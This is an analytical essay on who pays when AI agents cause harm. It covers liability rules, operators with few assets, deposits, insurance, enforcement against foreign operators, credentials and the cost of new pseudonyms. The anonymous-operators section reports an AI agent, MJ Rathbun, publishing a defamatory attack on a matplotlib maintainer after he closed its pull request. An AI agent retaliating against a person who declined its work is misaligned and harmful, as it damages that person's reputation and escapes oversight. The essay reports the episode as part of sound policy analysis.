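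The travel company does all three if it has only $30,000. Even when a sanction is certain, it doesn't hire the $5,000 approver. It also keeps running an agent that saves it $4,000 a year, because it expects to pay only $3,000 of the $10,000 a year that the hotels lose on average. And it doesn't buy insurance, because a fairly priced policy covering the full $100,000 would cost $10,000 a year, and 70% of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the hotels. Shavell proves that below some level of wealth even a cautious owner buys no insurance.

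### Negligence with limited assets

Shavell found that a shortage of assets is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the same $5,000 spent on precautions spares it more liability, and a poorer company will still find the precautions worth spending on.

| Rule, with a certain sanction | Yearly chance of paying without approver | With approver | Approver worth hiring if assets exceed |
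|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% | 2% | $62,500 |
| Negligence | 10% | 0% | $50,000 |
| Negligence, if the carelessness must have caused the accident | 8% | 0% | $62,500 |

In the last row, a careless company can again argue that some accidents would have happened even with an approver. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this argument removes the advantage of a negligence rule for a company with few assets, as it does for one that is hard to trace.

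Negligence can do slightly worse than strict liability. Suppose the company pays the approver from the same bank account that a court would seize. Under strict liability, an accident that bankrupts the company then costs it $5,000 less, because it has already spent that money on wages. This subsidy for care lowers the threshold to $61,250. Under negligence, a careful company never pays damages, so it gets no subsidy and the threshold stays at $62,500.

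In practice, the advantage of a negligence rule depends on how often a careless company can prove that care would have made no difference. Detailed logs of an agent's actions, which help victims in other ways, could make that easier to prove.

### Cheap agents and thinly funded companies

Someone who can cause a large chemical spill usually owns a plant or at least a lorry, which a court can seize. But running an agent takes little more than a subscription and a computer. With access to the right accounts, a student's agent could cancel as many bookings as one run by a large company.

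A rich company can also limit what it could be made to pay by running its agent through a subsidiary with little money. Suppose a travel group with $10 million sets up a subsidiary with $20,000 to run the agent. The subsidiary expects to pay $2,000 a year without an approver, and its total cost with one would be $5,400, so it doesn't hire one. The agent's credential correctly names the subsidiary as the operator. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically let people set up a company with no minimum capital.

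Courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means making shareholders pay for what their company did. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also mention a doctrine, recognised in most American states, that keeps former shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for a short time. But a hotel that had proved its case against the subsidiary would still have to win a second argument against the group.

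Arbel and colleagues want to give capable agents limited-liability companies, which might seem to invite this trick. They reply that limited liability isn't the same as no liability, and that existing doctrines would already reach the owners in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. Where prevention was impracticable, they argue, making the owner pay deters nothing. Here they overlook Shavell's point about risky activities, since an owner who can't make an agent safer can still decide not to run it. They do accept that experience may show owners should bear more of the cost.

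*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs that firms respond to limited liability in this way. One of these studies, on drilling, suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

### Minimum assets and deposits

A regulator could require operators to have a minimum amount of money before they run agents, and an issuer could require the same before granting credentials. In the travel example, a minimum of $62,500 would be enough under strict liability, because every company with more than that would hire the approver without being told to. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) proves that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm.

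A minimum-asset rule works by excluding poorer companies, including some whose agents do more good than harm. For example, it would shut down an agent that is worth $12,000 a year to a company with $30,000, even if the agent's expected harm without an approver is only $10,000. A company could also show the regulator $62,500 and pay it out to its owners the next day.

A deposit prevents the second problem because somebody else holds the money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version. Despite the name, it is a deposit, because the payouts come from the agent provider's own money. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as that the agent will never email anyone outside a list, and locks up a sum on a blockchain. The agent's software logs each action and sends the user a signed hash of the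 updated log, so the provider can't secretly alter it later. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts up a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or if the log doesn't match the hashes, the user wins.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents to record permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form, the figure rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

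If the travel company had a similar deposit and lost it in 79.8% of accidents, the deposit would have to exceed about $78,300 before the approver was worth hiring. False positives would then be a serious problem, because a user who filed a claim over a harmless session would have a 7.4% chance of winning the deposit. Only a bond of about $6,300 or more would deter such claims, and genuine victims would have to post it too.

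The hotels probably couldn't claim, because the system pays only registered claimants who took part in the session. The system also relies on the provider to install the logging honestly, and it misses work that the agent hands to other agents without logging. If one fault affects hundreds of users at once, later claimants wait until the provider adds more money.

A company with $30,000 can't put up $78,300. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to post a bond or carry insurance before certification. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes first making the people behind agents liable, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. Insurance is easier for a small company to afford because it pays only a yearly premium.

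### Compulsory insurance

A fair premium equals the claims an insurer expects to pay. Covering the travel company's full $100,000 would cost $10,000 a year without an approver and $2,000 with one. Hiring the approver saves $8,000 in premiums and costs $5,000 in wages, however little money the company has.

But this works only if the insurer can see whether the company employs an approver. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves the wages by not employing one. An insurer that expects this will charge $10,000. The table shows the yearly chance of an accident in each case under strict liability.

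| Company's assets | No insurance | Full cover, insurer can see the approver | Full cover, insurer can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| $70,000 | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The company with $70,000 would have hired the approver to protect its own money, but full insurance removes that reason. An insurer can require a deductible, but here it would have to exceed $62,500, which is more than the smaller company has. Shavell also points out that if an accident would bankrupt a company with or without insurance, paying the premium leaves it with less to lose and so less reason to be careful.

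Shavell proves that when insurers can observe how much care the insured takes, the best insurance requirement is better than the best minimum-asset rule. When they can't, either may be better. Even then, insurance improves a company's decision about whether to run an agent at all, because a company that has to pay a premium of $10,000 a year will run its agent only if the agent is worth more than that.

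An insurer can check the payroll for an approver, but the payroll doesn't show whether the approver reads anything before clicking "yes". Logs can help, since someone who approves 400 cancellations in a minute isn't reading them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and its customers' exposure. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using logs to give discounts for safeguards, and warns that insurance alone can make people careless.

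Trout describes a somewhat encouraging American study of drivers who let their car insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. But they had volunteered, and drivers who refuse monitoring may not respond the same way.

A credential is useful before any harm occurs. It can help an insurer connect logs and past claims to the right company, and it can show that the operator is insured. A hotel could then refuse bulk cancellations from agents whose operators are uninsured. The issuer would need to revoke the credential promptly when the insurance lapsed.

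### When insurers act as regulators

Insurers sometimes work to prevent accidents as well as setting prices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a system for AI modelled on nuclear liability and insurance. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, no other party would be liable, and the developers would have to carry insurance. In the United States, American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on insuring nuclear operators against liability for harm to third parties. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants, because serious accidents are too rare for past claims to show which plants are safe. Trout expects AI insurers to monitor developers in a similar way, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

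This plan is for a few large developers, and Trout's 2025 article gives reasons to doubt that it would work for a shopkeeper's agent. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above roughly $100 million. Small policies get standard terms and little individual scrutiny. In the studies Trout reviews, environmental insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills, but its effect on small, frequent pollution ranged from slightly helpful to harmful.

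An insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them. Trout cites research that found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging findings. Insurers have less to gain from helping customers avoid blame when liability is strict and clear. That is a reason to prefer strict liability, even if negligence works better for some companies with few assets.

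Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the subject, though the article says the company didn't fund the research. Trout's doubts about small policies are more credible because they come from someone in the business. The travel company's $100,000 policy is the kind that insurers tend to neglect. Agents could be an exception, since checking ten thousand logs with software costs far less than sending engineers to inspect as many workshops.

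### The insurance market in 2026

An insurance requirement is useful only if insurers sell the cover. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that one of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can produce text, code or other content, which probably includes most agents.

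Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use these exclusions. In July, one of the exclusions' drafters didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Berkley had gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that such exclusions can apply to statements by chatbots and virtual agents.

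Berkley's kind matters more to the travel company because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, whereas the hotels' losses are purely financial. To cover them, the company would more likely rely on a policy for professional errors.

Cyber insurers were more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. But these policies usually cover only losses from a security breach, and an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it. A cyber policy might pay if a stranger hijacks the travel agent, but might not if the agent misreads a message. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that work as designed, and for failures of a single model that affect many organisations.

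Shared failures are especially hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 travel companies each have an approver and pay a $2,000 annual premium, so the insurer collects $2 million a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year of $100,000 each, which the premiums just cover. If a faulty update makes every agent cancel bookings on the same day and the approvers miss it, the insurer owes $100 million, or 50 years of premiums. Lyons notes that insurers also have little loss history from which to estimate how likely such a failure is.

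Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the sellers of specialist insurance. ElevenLabs, whose technology runs more than three million voice agents, announced the first policy for such agents backed by AIUC-1, a certification standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification puts AI systems through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs says this allowed insurers to offer the cover. The insurers apparently wanted evidence of how the agents behave, as well as the name of the company behind them.

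The start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, Insurance Business, 2026). But the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers exclude AI risks more often than they expressly cover them. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, says in Hinton's article that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. A law that immediately required every operator to have one would stop many of them from using agents.

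### Making developers or hosts pay the rest

The law could instead make a richer party, such as the developer or the host (the company whose servers run the agent), pay whatever the operator can't. If the travel company has $30,000, the host would owe the other $70,000 after an accident. The host would expect to pay $7,000 a year without an approver and $1,400 with one. The $5,600 saving is enough to make the host insist on an approver, or even pay the approver's wages itself.

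Like an insurer, the host must be able to see what the operator does. Otherwise it can only raise its prices for everyone. Someone who runs an open model at home has no host, and the model's developer cannot control how they use it. Shavell also cites research showing that parties who are liable for others may reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose, so the host might be a thinly funded subsidiary too.

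Developers currently limit their liability to customers by contract. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A travel company that pays $200 a month could therefore recover at most $2,400 from the developer unless an exception applied. The hotels never agreed to those terms, so a law that let them claim directly from the developer would avoid the cap.

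### The cost to small operators

Financial requirements are hardest on small operators. Some of these operators should stop, because the harm their agents do and the expense of preventing it outweigh the agents' value, but the requirements would also shut out others whose agents do more good than harm. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners with less who would willingly pay the $100,000.

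Insurance excludes fewer of these operators, but the premium is due before the agent has earned anything. Shavell's later article suggests that firms may be able to borrow against their future profits, which is probably harder for a new business or a student. Premiums also have to cover the insurer's cost of assessing each customer. If that cost is $1,000, it adds 50% to a $2,000 premium but only 0.05% to a $2 million one. Trout's nuclear proposal accepts that insurance could be a barrier to new companies, but argues that making it compulsory keeps premiums down, because safe developers can't opt out and leave only the risky ones in the pool.

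A fairer rule would depend on how much damage the agent can do. A company with $30,000 can pay in full for a $20,000 accident, so even without insurance it has the right incentive to prevent one. If booking sites refused to let its agent cancel more than $20,000 of bookings without a person's approval, the law could exempt the company from insurance for that work. The limit would hold even if the agent misbehaved, because the booking sites would enforce it. But nobody can confidently estimate the largest possible loss from an agent that can use any website and write its own software, so a small operator would still need a policy for that kind of agent.

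## Operators in another country

Some operators can pay for the harm their agents do but keep their money where the victim's court has no power. Suppose the travel company is well known, has $1 million and is based abroad. The hotels can trace the cancellations to it 95% of the time, and a court would then hold it liable 90% of the time. The table compares a 10% chance of collecting the money with an 80% chance.

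| Chance of enforcement | Chance of sanction | Expected sanction | Yearly cost without approver | Yearly cost with approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0855 | $8,550 | $855 | $5,171 |
| 0.8 | 0.684 | $68,400 | $6,840 | $6,368 |

In the first row, the company doesn't hire the approver, because the wages are worth paying only if the expected sanction exceeds $62,500. A better credential would barely help, since even perfect tracing would raise the expected sanction only to $9,000. In the second row, the company has a representative in the hotels' country that must pay judgments against the company, has the money to do so, and can recover what it pays from the company. Hiring the approver then saves the company $472 a year. It saves money only if the chance of enforcement is above about 73%.

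### From a claim to a payment

If the hotels sue at home, the court must first decide whether it has jurisdiction over the company, meaning the power to judge it. American courts generally require a foreign defendant to have deliberately directed its activities at the state where the victim sues. A company that books rooms in Texas every month would probably meet this test. This is less clear if the agent picked the Texas hotel by itself and nobody at the company had heard of the hotel. A court could treat the agent's choice as the company's own, but the company would argue that it never deliberately directed its activities at Texas.

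Disputes over how far a country's law reaches foreign firms can last for years. The UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the parties were still arguing over the reach of UK law at a hearing in October 2026.

The hotels also have to serve the company, which means formally delivering the claim so that it can defend itself. A credential with a verified address makes this easier. In one American case, the Chinese authorities replied that the defendant's address didn't exist. The judge allowed service by email, the defendant never appeared, and the court entered a default. But serving papers in a way that violates a foreign country's basic rules can make the money harder to collect, because a court there may refuse to enforce the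 judgment.

If the company has no assets in the hotels' country, the hotels need a court abroad to recognise the judgment. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH)'s *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) obliges member countries to enforce many of one another's civil judgments without reopening the merits. HCCH lists the EU (except Denmark), the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra as members. The United States, Russia and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and China hasn't signed.

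Even between member countries, the convention often wouldn't help the hotels. It excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and administrative matters such as regulators' fines. For non-contractual claims, one route to enforcement requires death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, directly caused by an act in the country that gave the judgment. The hotels lost only money, and the company ran its agent from abroad. The hotels would need another basis for enforcement, such as the company having run the agent through a local branch or argued its case without contesting jurisdiction.

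A contract could supply that link. The convention covers judgments on a contract that the company had to perform in the hotels' country, unless its activities clearly had no purposeful and substantial connection to that country. It also covers judgments from a court that the two sides agreed could hear the case, though an older Hague treaty deals with agreements that allow only one country's courts. A booking site could require operators to accept the hotels' local courts before their agents may cancel anything. This would cost very little and, for a foreign operator, might help more than a stricter identity check.

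The convention also limits the use of higher damages to make up for poor tracing. If a court awarded $625,000 for a $100,000 loss, the company's home court could refuse to enforce the other $525,000.

Countries may also enforce foreign judgments under their own law. Most American states enforce ordinary money judgments from abroad, and Chinese courts have enforced some American ones since 2017. The hotels could also avoid the problem by suing where the company is based. But either course means paying foreign lawyers, which is hard to justify for a €12,000 loss.

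### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview is a useful test of how much identifying an operator helps hold it accountable, because every regulator knew who the company was. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports that European authorities had imposed roughly €100 million in penalties on Clearview for collecting people's photographs. By April 2025 it had paid none of them.

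Greece tried to deliver notice of its €20 million fine through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. Italy's state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. Clearview appeared to have no offices or assets in the EU, and it said EU data protection law didn't apply to it because it had no business or customers there. That law required Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but it never did. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists this failure among the violations behind a €30.5 million fine. Requiring a representative therefore doesn't ensure that a company that ignores fines will appoint one.

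These were fines, which courts abroad are much less willing to enforce than an order to compensate a victim, so the hotels would have a somewhat better chance of collecting than the regulators. The Dutch regulator also put pressure on Clearview without collecting anything, by warning Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using the service. Such a warning works against a foreign developer that wants local customers, but not against a foreign operator whose agent only contacts local victims.

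A local office doesn't guarantee quick payment either. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million. A court has to confirm the fines before the companies owe them. Unlike Clearview, companies such as Google and Meta have Irish operations that a court can reach, so much of this money may eventually be paid. But delay weakens deterrence. If the travel company discounts future payments at 5% a year and the award carries no interest, a two-year wait reduces its $68,400 expected sanction to about $62,000, and the approver is no longer worth hiring.

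### Laws that create somebody local

| Measure | Who is the local party? | Must it pay victims? | Does it cover foreign operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Title IV (US proposal) | An agent who accepts legal papers for a foreign developer | No | Only if they also count as developers |
| EU AI Act | A representative of a foreign provider | Not under this act | Yes, but they need a representative only if they also count as providers |
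| EU Product Liability Directive | An importer, representative or fulfilment service | Yes, for some harms to individuals | Only if they also count as manufacturers |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill on product liability for AI, a foreign developer would have to name a permanent U.S. resident to receive legal papers before it could make a product available in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of the people named and could ask a court to stop a developer that had named nobody from deploying its product in the country.

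This would solve the problem of service, but the person named doesn't have to have any assets and doesn't owe the developer's debts. Even if the travel company had to name someone, and doing so made a finding of liability certain, its expected sanction would rise only from $8,550 to $9,500. The company probably wouldn't have to name anyone, because messaging American hotels from abroad may not count as making a product available in the United States, even though the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that codes an agent for its own use.

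The EU AI Act applies more widely, covering foreign providers and deployers if the AI's output is used in the EU, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. A provider is roughly a developer, and a deployer is roughly an operator, though an operator that develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider. Only providers have to appoint a local representative, a rule that the European Commission's *Article 22* sets out for high-risk systems. The representative keeps technical documents for ten years, gives the authorities information and cooperates with them. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the authorities, so there may be no local contact when somebody needs one.

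This duty starts in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. A hotel-booking agent probably isn't high-risk, but the model it runs on may come under a parallel rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, which exempts most free, open models. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that regulators can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to appoint a representative, and may be able to fine representatives too. Those fines go to the state. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, the role exists so that someone in the EU can always give the authorities information about an AI system.

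The European Union's product liability rules do give victims someone to sue for money. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if a product's manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable as well. If there is neither, liability passes to the fulfilment service, a company that handles at least two of the product's storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch. If the victim can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

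This chain suits physical goods better than an agent that runs in the cloud. Nobody stores or dispatches the agent, and it may have no importer if customers subscribe directly on the developer's website. The authorised representative matters more. The directive defines one as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it on specified tasks, which seems to include a representative under the AI Act. If courts agree, a firm that handles some paperwork for a foreign developer could owe damages for a defective agent, so it would have good reason to ask the developer for a deposit before taking on the role.

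Operators mostly fall outside the directive. An operator that builds an agent for its own use can count as the agent's manufacturer, but the directive covers only products that somebody supplies or first uses in the EU. The directive also gives the hotels no claim for their financial losses. So none of the three measures would give the hotels the representative in the second row of the first table. A new rule could require a foreign operator to have a representative before its agent may cancel bookings in bulk. The representative would need at least about $91,400, because with less than that the company's expected sanction would again fall below $62,500.

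### Overseas sellers on online marketplaces

People harmed by faulty goods from online marketplaces have been in a similar position for years. In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan*, a Supreme Court of Texas case, a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control, which permanently damaged her esophagus. The seller's name on Amazon was "USA Shopping 7693". When her mother asked, Amazon identified the account holder as Hu Xi Jie, with an address in China. She sued and tried to serve Hu through the Texas Secretary of State, but Hu never responded.

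Texas law allows claims against some sellers who didn't make the product when the manufacturer is beyond a court's jurisdiction. Amazon had stored the remote control, taken the payment and arranged the delivery. But the court held in 2021, by five votes to two, that Amazon was not a "seller" because it never owned the product. The EU directive might have produced the opposite result, since storing and packaging goods is enough to make a company a fulfilment service.

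Courts in California went further than those in Texas. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned its buyer. A state appeals court held Amazon strictly liable in 2020 because it had placed itself between seller and buyer, as Steptoe's *Recent losing streak for online marketplaces signals developing liability trend* explains. The state's highest court declined to review the decision, according to CaseyGerry's *Key Online Marketplace Product Liability Litigation*. But the law firm WSGR found that most courts that had considered the question limited liability to sellers and manufacturers.

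The name on an account may also be false. In *Amazon.com Inc et al v. Pengyu Building Materials et al*, Amazon sued over counterfeit goods and found that the selling accounts listed invalid addresses and phone numbers. It needed a court's permission to demand records from email providers and a financial institution.

Newer laws require marketplaces to check sellers more carefully. Since 2023, the American INFORM Consumers Act has required them to verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar rules for traders. These checks should reduce the number of invented addresses, but they would have done little for the McMillans, who already had a name and an address for the seller. Neither law requires a foreign seller to keep money where its customers live.

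Court reports show that victims of serious injuries can know the seller's name and still be unable to collect. They can't show how often overseas sellers pay, because a seller who settles quickly leaves no judgment. Brand owners have done better against sellers of counterfeits. They often sue dozens of overseas sellers at once and ask an American court to freeze the money that marketplaces and payment companies hold for those sellers. The hotels would find this harder, because federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's unrelated money before judgment in an ordinary claim for damages. Freezes can also hurt honest sellers, who may lose access to their income before they hear of the case.

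For AI agents, a booking site could get the same result by contract. If it collects payments for the foreign travel company, it could hold back enough to cover a likely claim. The hotels could then collect without going to a foreign court or getting a ruling that the booking site itself is liable.

### Criminal charges

Criminal law mostly concerns operators who intended harm or knowingly risked it. An agent's accidental booking error is unlikely to be a crime, and no country would extradite the travel company's director for it. Extradition usually requires a treaty and an act that is a crime in both countries. Some countries, including China and Russia, don't extradite their own citizens.

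A credential that proves someone's guilt changes very little if they are content to stay at home under a friendly government. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and published their names and photographs, but none appears to have stood trial. Charges can still matter to people who travel. The same year, American agents took Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen card details, into custody in the Maldives, and a court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

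Managers of ordinary companies have more to lose. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint that could expose Clearview's executives to personal liability and even jail. noyb said the company had ignored earlier fines and bans. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, but an executive who wants to travel to Austria may take it more seriously than a fine on the company. Prosecutors would need to know what each executive decided, and they couldn't learn that from a credential that names only the company.

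States can also cooperate to seize money. Eight countries and the EU have signed a new treaty that strengthens authorities' power to confiscate criminal assets, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A government that shelters an operator is unlikely to help seize the operator's money.

### Credentials from other countries

A booking site in Spain can check the signature on a Chinese or Estonian credential as easily as a Spanish one. But it may know nothing about how the issuer checks identities, which makes it harder to decide whether to rely on the credential. EU countries already have to accept one another's approved national identity schemes for many public services, but those schemes identify people and companies, and don't oblige a Spanish hotel to deal with an Estonian's agent. The United Nations' trade law commission published a model law in 2022 under which a country would recognise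 a foreign identity system that is as reliable as its own. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, and they may disagree about what counts as equally reliable.

Recognition would also have to include help with tracing. In China's system, for example, two state bodies have to combine their records to produce a name, and a Spanish court can't compel either of them. If a foreign issuer discloses the name in only half of the cases where tracing would otherwise work, the chance of tracing falls from 0.95 to 0.475. The travel company's expected sanction is then $34,200 even with an 80% chance of enforcement, so it doesn't hire the approver. If the credential openly names a local representative, the hotels can claim from the representative without learning who the operator is.

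A lax issuer gives credentials to almost anyone, so holding one is almost no evidence that an operator is honest. A complicit state can do more damage. Governments give their spies false passports, and they could just as easily give a hacking group's AI agents valid credentials in the name of a company that exists only on paper. The signature would be genuine, but investigators who traced it would find only the paper company. The state could also register the group accurately and refuse every request for its name.

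Browser makers have rejected certificates from foreign issuers they didn't trust. CNNIC, a Chinese certificate authority, gave another company the power to issue certificates, and in 2015 that company issued unauthorised ones for Google's websites. Google and Mozilla then stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told residents to install a certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic, and the main browser makers blocked it. They could act quickly because a few companies decide which certificates most of the world's browsers accept. No similar group decides which agent credentials to accept yet, so each website or government would have to keep its own list of trusted issuers, and political disputes would probably influence some of those lists.

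Dropping an issuer also shuts out every honest operator who depends on it. A travel company in a country with a corrupt registry can't fix the registry, and it may have no other way to get a credential. A booking site could still accept the company's agent if the company left a large enough deposit with someone under the jurisdiction of the hotels' courts. The hotels could then collect up to that amount even if the name on the credential turned out to be false.

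## Anonymous operators and the cost of a new identity

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a small speed improvement from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, and Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's maintainers want a human involved in every new code contribution. The attack, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and the agent posted a link to it under the closed request (Willison, 2026).

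After an AI agent published a hit piece on Shambaugh, no one came forward as its operator for several days. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he warned that one person could run a hundred such agents with no risk of being found.

### What Shambaugh could trace

GitHub's public activity records show that the MJ Rathbun account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours into this period, which suggests that software was doing the work. Shambaugh could not identify the operator from these records or from the agent's use of OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers.

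The operator contacted Shambaugh in mid-February but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh recounts in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the operator called the agent a social experiment. The operator told him that the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything it did. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

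Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, which may be too strong. GitHub and the model companies probably had email addresses, connection records or payment details, and a court might have ordered them to disclose these. But Shambaugh would have had to sue an unknown person, and the records could have led only to a throwaway email address.

Shambaugh also couldn't establish what the operator had done. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and to have sent the agent only replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person had only pretended to be an agent. A court could have questioned the operator if it had a name, though the name alone wouldn't have settled what happened.

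The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. No other sanction is publicly known, and anyone with an email address can open another account.

By contrast, when the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, the site retracted the article and its reporter apologised. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh points out that readers knew whom to blame and that the site had a reputation to win back.

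### Sanctions that need no court

An issuer can revoke an operator's credential, websites can block the operator's agents, and customers can stop dealing with the operator. These sanctions also work on operators who are abroad or have no money for a court to seize. They don't require a legal name, as long as the operator can't return under a new identity.

Suppose an operator's good standing on a booking site is worth $20,000 in future profits, and the site detects half of all frauds. If a ban is permanent, the operator expects to lose $10,000 for each fraud, so the ban deters any fraud that would gain less than that. Now suppose the operator can buy a false identity for $50 and lose $500 of business while the new account waits for full access. The ban then costs only $550, and it deters only frauds worth less than $275. In general, exclusion deters a fraud if

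*d* × min(*S*, *c*) > *g*,

where *d* is the chance of detection, *S* is the value of the operator's standing, *c* is the full cost of replacing it and *g* is the gain from the fraud. Better detection barely helps when *c* is small. Even if the site caught every fraud, a $550 replacement cost would deter only those worth less than $550. If each fraud brings in $1,000 and the operator keeps the money when caught, it commits two frauds per identity on average, earning $2,000 for every $550 it spends.

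Exclusion is even weaker against carelessness. The approver in the earlier travel example costs $5,000 a year and makes an accident eight percentage points less likely. With a 0.5 chance of detection, the threat of exclusion alone would make the approver worth hiring only if the company had standing worth more than $125,000 that it could not replace.

The booking site could make replacement more expensive by treating every new account with suspicion. If that suspicion cost a returning fraudster another $8,000 in lost business, the ban would deter frauds worth up to $4,275, but every honest newcomer would lose the $8,000 too.

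### Why newcomers have to pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) prove that communities can't avoid this trade-off as long as new identities are free. They model an online community as an endless series of rounds in which players meet in random pairs and each player either cooperates or cheats.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
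| You cooperate | You get 1 | You lose 1 |
| You cheat | You get 2 | You get 0 |

After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive, so a player stays for 1/*α* rounds on average. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier. If players can't change their identifiers, a mild punishment is enough to keep them honest, in which others cheat the offender in the next round and then forgive. The offender gains 1 point by cheating and loses 2 in the next round.

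If identifiers are free, an offender can return under a new name and avoid punishment. In theory, the players could deter offences by threatening to stop cooperating for good after an offence by anyone, but a single typing error or malicious player would then end all cooperation.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them in a certain share of meetings, *q*. An established player then does better than a newcomer by (2 − *α*)*q* points per round. A player who cheats has a 1 − *α* chance of still being there in the next round to suffer the loss of status. To cancel the 1 point gained by cheating, *q* must be at least

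1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)),

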